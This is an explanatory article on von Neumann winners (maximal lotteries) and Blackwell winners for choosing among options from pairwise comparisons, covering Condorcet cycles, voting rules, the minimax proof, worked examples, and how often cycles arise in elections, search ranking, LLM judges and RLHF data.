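# Von Neumann winners and Blackwell winners: choosing the best option from pairwise comparisons

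## What counts as the best option when all we have is pairwise comparisons?

A pairwise comparison is a judgment between two options, such as which of two candidates would govern better or which of two chatbot answers is more useful. People find these judgments easy to make, and developers of language models collect them in large numbers. But voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that every option can lose to some other option, which makes it unclear what "best" means. Von Neumann winners and Blackwell winners are two ways of choosing in that situation. A von Neumann winner is a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for drawing one option at random, that wins at least half the time against every option. A Blackwell winner extends the idea to comparisons on several criteria, such as speed and safety.

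### Comparing instead of scoring

Untrained people can compare two images because a comparison needs no shared scale, and comparing is usually faster than scoring each image from 1 to 5. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), a manual for researchers who measure perception, describes the problems with scores. Observers need careful training before they know which number belongs to which image. Even after training, different observers use the scale differently, and one observer's use of it can change from day to day.

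Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. They gave each painting marks from 1 to 5, and they also looked at pairs and named the better painting or declared a tie. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the experts agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the marks. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 marks, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), annotators of image captions likewise agreed more when they made comparisons, and they also worked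 faster.

Comparisons put the paintings in order, but the order has no fixed units and doesn't show whether the top painting is any good. Zhao and colleagues had to bring back the marks to anchor the scale.

Pairwise comparisons also suit machine learning because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor describe in a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a scoring rule by hand.

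The answers go into a table called the preference matrix. Its entry P(a,b) is the probability that a judge prefers option a to option b or, when there are many judges, the share of them who prefer a. Since one of the two must win, P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1, and an option set against itself gets 1/2. Option a "beats" option b when P(a,b) is above 1/2. Some papers, such as *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), fill the table with margins instead, which hold the same information. The margin is 2P(a,b) − 1, so a tie is 0, a certain win is 1 and a certain loss is −1.

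### How consistent people produce a cycle

It would be convenient if the matrix always put the options in order. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered in the 1780s that it need not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the smallest example. Three voters rank three options:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
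| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

Each voter has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the votes are added up. Preferences that contain such a cycle are called intransitive. Dudík and colleagues make the same point about the users of a search engine, who can have intransitive preferences as a population even if each user is consistent. How often this happens depends a good deal on who is comparing what.

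### Three kinds of winner

The most natural definition of the best option is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a two-way contest. If one exists, a majority would vote down any proposal to replace it.

Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary, wanted the size of each victory to count as well. An option's Borda score is its average chance of winning against each of the other options, and the Borda winner has the highest score. A Copeland winner wins the most two-way contests, regardless of margin.

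These definitions can give different winners even when there is no cycle. The encyclopedia describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate wins all three of her contests, by 13 votes to 8, 14 to 7 and 11 to 10, so she is both the Condorcet winner and the Copeland winner. The candidate she beat 11 to 10 wins his other two contests 13 to 8 and 21 to 0. He has 44 votes in total to her 38, so he is the Borda winner.

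*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) gives an extreme example of this contrast. Suppose a company is choosing a T-shirt design, and one design beats every other with probability 0.51. A second design always wins, except against the first, which it beats with probability 0.49. With ten designs on offer, the first has a Borda score of 0.51 and the second a score of about 0.94. Jamieson and colleagues think it clear that the company should print the second. Their practical reason is that a small error in measuring the 0.51 could make the first design appear to lose to another, but wouldn't change which of the two has the higher Borda score.

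Defenders of the Condorcet winner reply that a narrow majority of customers who see only those two shirts will prefer the first. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) takes this view, and counts it as an advantage of the Copeland winner that it is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, while the Borda winner may not be.

Donald Saari, a mathematician who favours Borda, has a deeper argument than the T-shirt one. It uses Condorcet's example of 81 voters, in which the Condorcet winner beats the Borda winner by 41 votes to 40. Saari noticed that 33 of those voters fall into groups whose rankings form a balanced circle, like those of the three voters above. If a balanced circle expresses no collective opinion, those 33 votes cancel out, and 28 of the remaining 48 voters prefer the Borda winner. But someone who cares about two-way contests has no reason to accept that premise, because removing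 the 33 voters changes who wins this one. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no voting rule can both cancel such circles and always elect the Condorcet winner. The encyclopedia describes the debate as unsettled.

### A cycle with numbers

Uneven margins make a cycle more interesting than the three voters' tidy one. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. The full preference matrix, with each option's Borda score and number of wins, is:

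| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1 |
| **C** | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 |

The Borda score leaves out the contest of an option with itself, so for A it is (0.60 + 0.20)/2 = 0.40.

There is no Condorcet winner here, since A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. Copeland's count produces a three-way tie, as it does in any cycle of three options, because each option has one win. Borda's average always produces a winner or a tie for first place, and here B and C tie for first while A comes last. But 60% of judgments favour A over B, and 70% favour B over C, so whichever leader we choose loses to another option.

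The example of the three voters cannot fully explain these numbers. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a population of such people the three shares add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1. If the same group of judges answers all three questions, at least a tenth of them must have circular preferences. Condorcet thought that a voting method should ignore such people. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers train language models, counts such intransitivity among the things to expect of human preferences when the options are complex.

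### One number for each option

Most developers who train language models on comparisons never have to deal with cycles, because their method turns the comparisons back into scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that fits their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, under a penalty that keeps it close to the model they started with. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which P(a,b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))). Only the difference between two scores matters, as with the Elo ratings of chess players. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026)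 points out that this model rules out cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, then r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so the model has to predict that A beats C, even if every judge prefers C to A.

When the model is fitted to a cycle, the fitted numbers rank the responses by Borda score, according to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any number to any response. In the running example, with all three pairs compared equally often, B and C get the same number and A gets one that is 0.41 lower. The fitted model therefore predicts that A beats B 40% of the time and B beats C 50% of the time, but the true figures are 60% and 70%. Some developers first reduce each pair to its majority verdict and discard the percentages. Halpern and colleagues note that the ranking then becomes Copeland's.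 In both cases the developers are using a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

Huang and colleagues rely on a theorem that splits any pattern of pairwise preferences, in exactly one way, into a ranking and a pure cycle. In the running example, the pure cycle has A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 70% of the time. The ranking part takes ten percentage points from A in both of its contests, so A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. Averaging over opponents removes the cycle, because each option in it wins 70% of the time against one opponent and 30% against the other. This leaves only A's handicap, which is all that the Bradley-Terry numbers can represent.

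More expressive models can represent cyclic preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes one that gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single number, and reports that it captured cyclic preferences in data built to contain them. But even when a model represents a cycle accurately, we still have to decide which option to use.

### Lotteries and games

Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. Rock loses to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock, so no move is best. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A player who always shows rock will lose every round once the opponent notices. A player who picks each move at random with probability 1/3 can't be exploited, because against any move they will, on average, win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie the rest. Game theorists call such a random rule a mixed strategy.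 The probabilities matter, because a player who shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each will, on average, lose half the rounds and win only a quarter against an opponent who always shows paper.

A preference matrix defines a game of the same kind. Two players each choose an option without knowing the other's choice. A judge compares the two options, and the player whose option is preferred takes a point from the other. A player's average gain is the margin of their option over the other player's. A mixed strategy is a lottery over the options.

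In the running example, a player who always names A wins 20% of the time against an opponent who names C. Always naming C guarantees 30%, and always naming B guarantees 40%, the most that any fixed choice can guarantee. A lottery that picks A, B and C with equal probability does better, winning about 57% of the time against A and about 47% against either B or C. It still falls slightly short of 50% against B and C because the three margins are unequal, so the probabilities should be unequal too. With the right probabilities, a lottery can reach 50% against every opponent.

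## What is a von Neumann winner, and why does one always exist?

A von Neumann winner is a lottery that wins at least half the time, on average, against any option. Dudík and colleagues gave it that name in 2015, though the idea is fifty years older. To state it exactly, write w(a) for the weight of option a, meaning the probability that the lottery picks it. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. Against an option b, the lottery's chance of winning is the average of the entries P(a,b), with each option a counted according to its weight. The lottery is a von Neumann winner if

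Σ w(a)P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 for every option b,

where the sum runs over all options a. Dudík and colleagues use margins, so in their version the sum has to be at least 0.

The definition only requires a von Neumann winner to beat or tie each single option, but a von Neumann winner also beats or ties every other lottery. Its chance of beating a lottery is a weighted average of its chances of beating that lottery's options, and an average of numbers that are all at least 1/2 is at least 1/2.

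This guarantee holds only before the draw. If the lottery picks A in the running example, 80% of judgments will still favour C over A. The calculation also assumes that a lottery's chance of winning is the average of its options' chances. This linearity assumption follows from arithmetic when the judges see only the option drawn, but someone judging the lottery itself might disagree with it, for example because they dislike uncertainty.

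An option can also be a rule for choosing, such as one that picks a page of results for each query to a search engine. Dudík and colleagues call such a rule a policy and treat each policy as one option. The matrix entry for two policies is the average result of comparing them over the queries that users send. A von Neumann winner is then a lottery over policies, and the rest of the definition stays the same.

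### The existence proof

The proof uses the two-player game described earlier, in which the gains are margins. In the running example, the gains of the player who chooses the row are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| **B** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

Each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, because A's margin over B is the negative of B's margin over A. Mathematicians call such a table skew-symmetric. Every preference matrix produces one, since P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. The game is therefore symmetric, meaning the players could swap roles without changing their prospects.

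Suppose one player has to announce a lottery and the other may respond to it. The responder can always avoid losing on average by copying the announced lottery, because a then meets b exactly as often as b meets a, so the margins cancel and the average gain is 0. Every lottery therefore has a reply that at least ties with it. A von Neumann winner has to meet a stronger condition, since it is a single lottery that at least ties with every reply. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no single move does that.

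John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 closes this gap. Write G(w,u) for the average gain of a player who uses lottery w against an opponent who uses lottery u. In any zero-sum game with a finite number of options,

max over w of [min over u of G(w,u)] = min over u of [max over w of G(w,u)].

The left side is the most that a player can guarantee when the opponent sees w and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the most the same player can get when the opponent must announce first. Announcing first is usually a disadvantage when players must choose fixed moves, but by this theorem it is no disadvantage when they can use lotteries. Both sides equal the same number, which game theorists call the value of the game.

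The right side is at least 0, because the player moves second there and can copy the opponent. The left side is at most 0, because the opponent moves second there and can copy the player. The two sides are equal, so both are 0. Some lottery therefore gains at least 0 on average against every opponent, which means that it wins at least half the time and is a von Neumann winner.

This argument holds even if the preferences are intransitive or the judges are inconsistent. The number of options has to be finite, but it can be enormous. For example, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) take the options to be all the responses a language model could give up to some maximum length.

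### Solving the running example

The proof shows that a suitable lottery exists but doesn't give its weights. For a cycle of three options, we can find them by hand.

A von Neumann winner ties exactly with every option to which it gives weight. It ties with itself overall, so if it beat one of its own options it would have to lose to another. In a cycle of three it also has to use all three options. If it used only two, the one that beats the other would also beat the mixture. So the lottery must tie with A, with B and with C, and in each contest its gains must equal its losses:

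- Against A, C wins and B loses, so 0.6 w(C) = 0.2 w(B).
- Against B, A wins and C loses, so 0.2 w(A) = 0.4 w(C).
- Against C, B wins and A loses, so 0.4 w(B) = 0.6 w(A).

The weights of A, B and C must therefore be in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.2. In any cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the *other* two. Here A's weight comes from B's margin of 0.4 over C, B's from C's margin of 0.6 over A, and C's from A's margin of 0.2 over B. Dividing by the total of 1.2 gives A a weight of 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6.

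We can check the result against the original percentages:

| Opponent | From A (1/3) | From B (1/2) | From C (1/6) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/3 × 0.50 | 1/2 × 0.40 | 1/6 × 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **B** | 1/3 × 0.60 | 1/2 × 0.50 | 1/6 × 0.30 | 0.50 |
| **C** | 1/3 × 0.20 | 1/2 × 0.70 | 1/6 × 0.50 | 0.50 |

A gets twice the weight of C, even though A has the lowest Borda score and C shares the highest. C gets the least weight of the three, despite having the most decisive victory. This is because C is in the lottery only to make up for B's losses to A. C beats A so heavily that a small weight is enough, and any more would make the lottery lose to B.

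Now suppose C improves and beats A 90% of the time instead of 80%. The margin between them rises to 0.8, and the weights become about 29% for A, 57% for B and 14% for C. C's weight has fallen even though C did better, and B has gained from a change in a contest between the other two. Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, acknowledge this behaviour in the voting rule they built on these lotteries. It makes the weights a poor measure of how good each option is.

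### Any number of options

With more than three options we usually don't know in advance which ones will receive weight, so there is no equally simple formula. But the definition consists only of sums and inequalities, and that makes the search a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that widely available software can solve. The unknowns are the weights and one more number, t, which is the lottery's chance of winning against its most dangerous opponent:

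- Maximise t,
- subject to Σ w(a)P(a,b) ≥ t for every option b,
- with Σ w(a) = 1 and w(a) ≥ 0 for every option a.

In the running example, the inequality for opponent A is 0.5 w(A) + 0.4 w(B) + 0.8 w(C) ≥ t. By the existence proof, the largest possible t is always 1/2, so any other answer indicates a mistake in the table or the software. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies the method to ranking AI agents, notes that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

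Most of the difficulty is in finding which options receive weight. Each of these options must tie with the lottery, so once we know which they are, we can replace their inequalities with equations. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses this to reduce the problem to a system of linear equations, as in the three-option cycle.

A linear program needs the whole table, which nobody can write out for all the possible responses of a language model, so developers have to approximate the lottery from samples. A good approximation doesn't need many options. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that some lottery over a limited number of candidates has an average margin of at least −ε against every opponent. The number needed is at most proportional to 1/ε², however many candidates stand. For zero-sum games in general, the corresponding bound also grows with the logarithm of the number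 of options.

### When one option takes all the weight

If there is a Condorcet winner c, the von Neumann winner always picks it, because any lottery that sometimes picks something else loses to c on average. Such a lottery ties with c when it picks c and has a negative margin against c when it picks anything else.

The size of c's victories doesn't affect its weight. The T-shirt design that beats every other with probability 0.51 gets all the weight, even though another design wins nearly all its contests easily. Likewise, when there are only two options, the one that 51% of judges prefer gets all the weight.

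The weights of a von Neumann winner don't reflect how many people support each option, as they would if we picked a voter at random and chose that voter's favourite. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, compare the two methods in an electorate where five-sixths of the voters put one option first and the remaining sixth put another first. Picking a random voter selects the minority's favourite one time in six, but the von Neumann winner never selects it, because the majority's favourite is a Condorcet winner. A von Neumann winner gives weight to more than one option only when there is no Condorcet winner, or when exact ties leave several lotteries equally good.

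### Is there only one?

Exact ties are why a preference matrix can have more than one von Neumann winner. If there are only two options and they tie, every lottery over them is a von Neumann winner. Any mixture of two von Neumann winners is also one, so a matrix has either exactly one or infinitely many.

There can be more than one von Neumann winner only if there is an exact coincidence among the margins. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the set of matrices where this happens as negligible. It cannot happen when an odd number of voters rank all the options without ties. Every margin, counted in votes, is then odd, and Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997 that a symmetric zero-sum game with odd margins has only one solution.

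Having more than one von Neumann winner isn't so rare in a small electorate with an even number of voters. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters each, and only about 77% of them had a unique solution. For the rest, they propose using the most balanced lottery, which is the one whose squared probabilities have the smallest sum. If two options tie with each other and beat all the others, this lottery gives each a probability of one half.

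### How many options receive weight?

When the von Neumann winner is unique, it always gives weight to an odd number of options. The number can't be two, because the lottery ties with each option it uses, so the two options would have to tie with each other. We could then move a little weight from one to the other without making the lottery lose to anything, so it wouldn't be the only von Neumann winner. (If the lottery also ties with an option it doesn't use, the conclusion is the same but needs a separate argument.) *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) rules out every even number. The proof uses the fact that a skew-symmetric table with an odd number of rows always has determinant zero. If we set aside one of an even number of options, we can therefore shift the weights of the rest without changing the lottery's results against any of them.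 We can make this shift in two directions, and one of them also doesn't worsen the lottery's result against the option we set aside.

Brandl also calculates that if the margins were independent random numbers, distributed symmetrically around zero, every set with an odd number of options would be equally likely to be the set that receives weight. Three options have four such sets. In three of them a single option receives all the weight, and in the fourth all three options share it, so a cycle would occur a quarter of the time. With 21 options, the lottery would use about half of them on average.

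Preferences that come from rankings are much more orderly than that. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated elections with 21 options and 501 voters with randomly generated rankings. The lottery used 2.87 options on average, and five or more in about 21% of the elections. Dudík and colleagues found even smaller numbers when they used simulated clicks to compare rules for ranking web pages. In more than a million preference matrices, the von Neumann winner nearly always used one or three rules. It used five in fewer than 0.03% of cases, and never more than five. Both studies relied on simulated judges, but they suggest that a von Neumann winner is usually a choice among a few strong options, even when many are available.

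### One idea, many names

Voting theorists call these lotteries maximal lotteries. Germain Kreweras described them in 1965, and Fishburn (1984) gave the first detailed study in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*. Fishburn wanted a way to elect someone when majority preferences form a cycle. He proposed constructing a lottery that the electorate likes at least as much as every other lottery, then drawing the winner from it.

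In the 1990s researchers reached the same idea through tournaments, tables that record only which option beats which. David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan proved that a tournament without ties has exactly one such lottery. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton studied the options this lottery can pick and called them the bipartisan set, a name proposed by the economist Roger Myerson. The name fits because the game can be seen as a contest between two parties that each choose a platform.

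Rivest and Shen, computer scientists at MIT, arrived at maximal lotteries in 2010 by asking how to tell which of two voting rules is better. In their comparison, both rules choose a winner from the same ballots, and each scores a point for every voter who prefers its choice. A rule that draws its winner from a maximal lottery never loses on average to any other rule. Rivest and Shen credited Fishburn and Kreweras, and thought such methods had received too little attention. For people who object to lotteries, they suggested a variant that always elects the candidate with the largest weight. This variant lacks the guarantee, since in the running example it elects B, which loses to A 60% of the time.

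Dudík and colleagues were studying dueling bandits, a machine learning problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most earlier work had assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. They wanted a goal that always exists, and they named it the von Neumann winner after John von Neumann, whose theorem guarantees that there is one.

Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, says these notions were discovered repeatedly because they are all the equilibrium of a zero-sum game in disguise. He adds another name, the randomized Condorcet winner. Two recent papers on voting, *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), call the game the Condorcet game. Biologists also use these games, as Brandl describes, to model species that compete in pairs.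 Each weight is then a species' share of a stable population, and a species with zero weight dies out.

### Margins or only majorities

These researchers solved slightly different games. Kreweras and the tournament theorists looked only at which option wins each contest, while Rivest and Shen, and later Dudík and colleagues, used the margins. Fishburn's framework allows both, because it lets us rescale the margins before solving the game. Leaving them unchanged gives the margin version, and replacing every win by 1 and every loss by −1 gives what we can call the majority version.

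In the running example, the majority version turns all three margins into 1, so the three-option formula gives A, B and C a weight of 1/3 each. The weights are equal for every cycle of three, whatever the sizes of the original margins. But we saw that equal weights win slightly less than half the time against B and C, so this lottery is not a von Neumann winner by the definition of Dudík and colleagues.

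Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give an example in which the difference matters much more. A hundred voters rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Z | X | Y |
| 48 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |

Suppose X beats Y by 97 votes to 3, Y beats Z by 51 to 49, and Z beats X by 52 to 48. The majority version gives each option a third, so it picks Y a third of the time even though 97 of the 100 voters prefer X to Y. The margin version weights each option in proportion to the margin between the other two (2, 4 and 94 votes), which gives X 2%, Y 4% and Z 94%.

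The majority version needs less information than the other version because it uses only the winner of each contest. Developers can therefore use it even if they have kept only the majority verdicts. The two versions always agree when there is a Condorcet winner. In theory they can differ so much that they have no option in common, but Brandl, Brandt and Stricker found only a handful of such cases in millions of simulated elections.

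## How often is there no single option that beats all the others?

A lottery is needed only when there is no Condorcet winner, so the practical value of von Neumann winners depends on how often that happens. It is probably uncommon with a few options and many judges. It becomes much more likely as the number of options grows, especially when the options are close in quality or only a few people judge each pair. But many of the cycles that researchers count come from ties, chance or the order in which a judge sees the options.

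### A cycle may not involve the best options

A table can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four chatbot responses. The first three form a cycle, with winning shares of 51%, 51% and 54%. The fourth beats each of them, with shares of 53%, 52% and 51%. The von Neumann winner puts all its probability on the fourth, so the cycle doesn't affect it, but the cycle still prevents a reward model from ranking all four responses correctly.

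Conversely, if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every option loses to at least one other, so we can start at any option and keep moving to one that beats it. Since the number of options is finite, this path must eventually return to an option it has already visited.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the options divide into ranked groups. Each group is either a single option or a cycle, and everything in a higher group beats everything in a lower one. The von Neumann winner uses only options from the top group. A table can have a cycle in a lower group and still have a Condorcet winner, so counting every table with a cycle overstates how often the Condorcet winner is missing.

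### What happens when voters rank at random

Suppose three voters each rank three options at random. Each voter has six possible rankings, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Only 12 of them, about 5.6%, produce a cycle, because the three rankings have to form a circle like the one in Condorcet's example. When Liu and colleagues modeled large populations by randomly drawing the share of people who hold each ranking, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. With three options and no ties, a cycle always means there is no Condorcet winner.

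With many options, a cycle is almost certain. Suppose three voters rank 300 options at random, and the options are divided into 100 separate groups of three. Each group has a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others, so the chance that no group has one is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The chance of no cycle at all is even lower, because cycles can also run across groups. Liu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of voters greater than two, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as options are added.

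Condorcet winners become rare more slowly. When three voters rank the options at random, a Condorcet winner exists about 94% of the time with 3 options, 68% with 10, 26% with 100 and 15% with 300. Mark Garman and Morton Kamien conjectured in 1968 that the chance approaches zero as the number of options grows, and Robert May proved it in 1971. In 2022, Lisa Sauermann found the exact rate for any odd number of voters m. With n options, the chance eventually falls in proportion to n^(−(m−1)/(m+1)). For three voters this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of options halves the chance.

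Liu and colleagues allow for some options being more popular than others. In their model, each person builds a ranking by drawing options one at a time, and more popular options tend to be drawn earlier. Sauermann's rate still holds, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as no option is more than some fixed number of times as popular as another, so even a strong favourite will eventually lose to another option as more are added.

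But the favourite loses because the panel of judges is small. Suppose one response is ten times as popular as each of its rivals, so that 91% of the population prefers it to any given rival. A majority of a three-person panel will prefer the rival about 2.3% of the time, so against 100 rivals the favourite loses about two contests on average. With a large enough panel, it would win them all. The population's preferences in this model follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which rules out cycles.

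The theorem keeps the number of judges fixed while the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues think this suits language models, which can produce endless responses for a limited number of labellers to judge. That is a fair description of the data, but the cycles in their model come from having few labellers, so they don't show that the wider population has cyclic preferences.

### Elections

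Elections usually have few candidates and many voters, so we can learn little about them from these results for large numbers of options. Voters also don't rank candidates at random. Suppose the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that, ignoring ties, there is then always a Condorcet winner.

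The candidate who beats all the others is the favourite of the median voter, the voter in the middle when we line up the voters by their favourites. Any rival to the left of this candidate loses the votes of the median voter and everyone further right, who together make up more than half of the electorate. The same argument works for a rival to the right.

Real political disagreements don't fit perfectly on one line, and cycles do occur. For a real-world example, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard. We can't work out a rate from such examples, but we should expect cycles to be rarer when an electorate's disagreements follow a single dimension more closely.

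### Search engines

Dudík and colleagues also used their simulated comparisons of web-page rankings to test how often a Condorcet winner exists. They drew random subsets from 136 ranking rules in a Microsoft dataset. To compare two rules, they mixed the two lists of results into one and simulated which results a user would click. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets got larger. They concluded that assuming a Condorcet winner exists was too unreliable to be practical.

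In an experiment that Masrour Zoghi and others published in 2014, simulated users examined every result carefully. Dudík and colleagues repeated it with simulated users who wanted general information about a broad topic, which they considered more realistic.

This choice affects the answer. According to *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, the full set of rules has a Condorcet winner if the simulated users examine everything or are looking for one particular page, but not if they want general information. The simulations used people's judgments of which pages were relevant, but no clicks from real people. They are good evidence that a missing Condorcet winner is a realistic possibility in search, but weaker evidence about how often it happens with real users.

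### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to compare the answers of others. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two such judges from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge compared the answers of three models to 805 instructions, for each of four trios of models. The judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers averaged the results and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

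The share of instructions with inconsistent verdicts depended heavily on these ties:

| Judge | Counting near-ties as ties | Counting every lead as a win |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4-Turbo** | 4.0% to 8.5% | 0.25% to 2.9% |
| **GPT-3.5-Turbo** | 20.9% to 22.9% | 0.25% to 2.0% |

The first column includes cases where A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C. These cases are inconsistent, but they aren't cycles, and A is still unbeaten. The second column is a better measure of how often there was no Condorcet winner.

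GPT-3.5-Turbo's low figures in that column don't show that it is a good judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging over both orders left many results close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined which side of 50% those results fell on. Such a bias could keep the figures low, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

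Order effects also account for most of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency. In the trio of most similar models, its verdicts were inconsistent on 68 instructions, counting ties. In 67 of these, swapping the answers had reversed at least one verdict. The other was the only inconsistent case among the 217 instructions where order never mattered. Xu and colleagues are right to conclude that order isn't the only cause, but one case in 217 is very few. Order probably matters most when the answers are almost equally good, so its effect is hard to separate from that of close quality.

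Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before deciding made it less sensitive to order but more inconsistent overall. The number of instructions with inconsistent judgments rose from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 when every lead counted as a win.

Most of these problems disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions to compare whole models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 models then contained no cycle. When the researchers instead used one randomly chosen verdict for each pair of answers, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle was probably noise, since it was absent when they used all the verdicts. Averaging over instructions is less helpful to developers who want to know which response to a particular prompt is best.

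### Judging one requirement at a time

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual prompts with larger sets of responses. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote several responses to each of 100 prompts held out of training, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B, judged the responses in pairs. Each prompt came with a checklist of requirements for a good response. In one version, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave an overall verdict, and in the other it judged each item separately.

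The researchers counted prompts with any cycle separately from prompts with no Condorcet winner, because a cycle might involve only weak responses. Both judges often produced cycles once there were enough responses to compare. Judging the items separately made cycles and prompts without a Condorcet winner less common, but eliminated neither.

A likely reason is that an overall verdict combines several criteria, and the judge may weigh them differently from one pair to the next. Zhang and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 described this cause of intransitive preferences in people. Judging one item at a time avoids weighing criteria, but the judge can still be inconsistent about a single item. The results of Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. When they gave GPT-4-Turbo a whole checklist, the number of inconsistent instructions fell only from 68 to 64, and it stayed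 at 23 when every lead counted as a win.

The improvement that Zhang and colleagues found is an average over items, so it may not show how many prompts still have a cycle on at least one item. Suppose a prompt has five items, each with an independent 10% chance of a cycle. The chance of a cycle on at least one item is then 41%. Anyone who wants a response that does well on every item has to deal with every such cycle.

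Ties may also explain some of the cases with no Condorcet winner. If two responses both meet a requirement perfectly, neither may beat the other, and then no response beats all the rest. Such a tie is much less troubling than a cycle, because either response would be a good choice.

### Human annotators

The comparisons that developers collect from people are poorly suited to measuring cycles. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that usually no more than one person labels each comparison, so the data don't show how many others would agree with that person's choice.

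Collecting only one person's verdict on each pair can easily create a cycle that the population's majority preferences don't have. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. If we ask a different, randomly chosen person about each pair, the three answers will form a cycle 24% of the time. Even with 90% majorities, this would happen 9% of the time.

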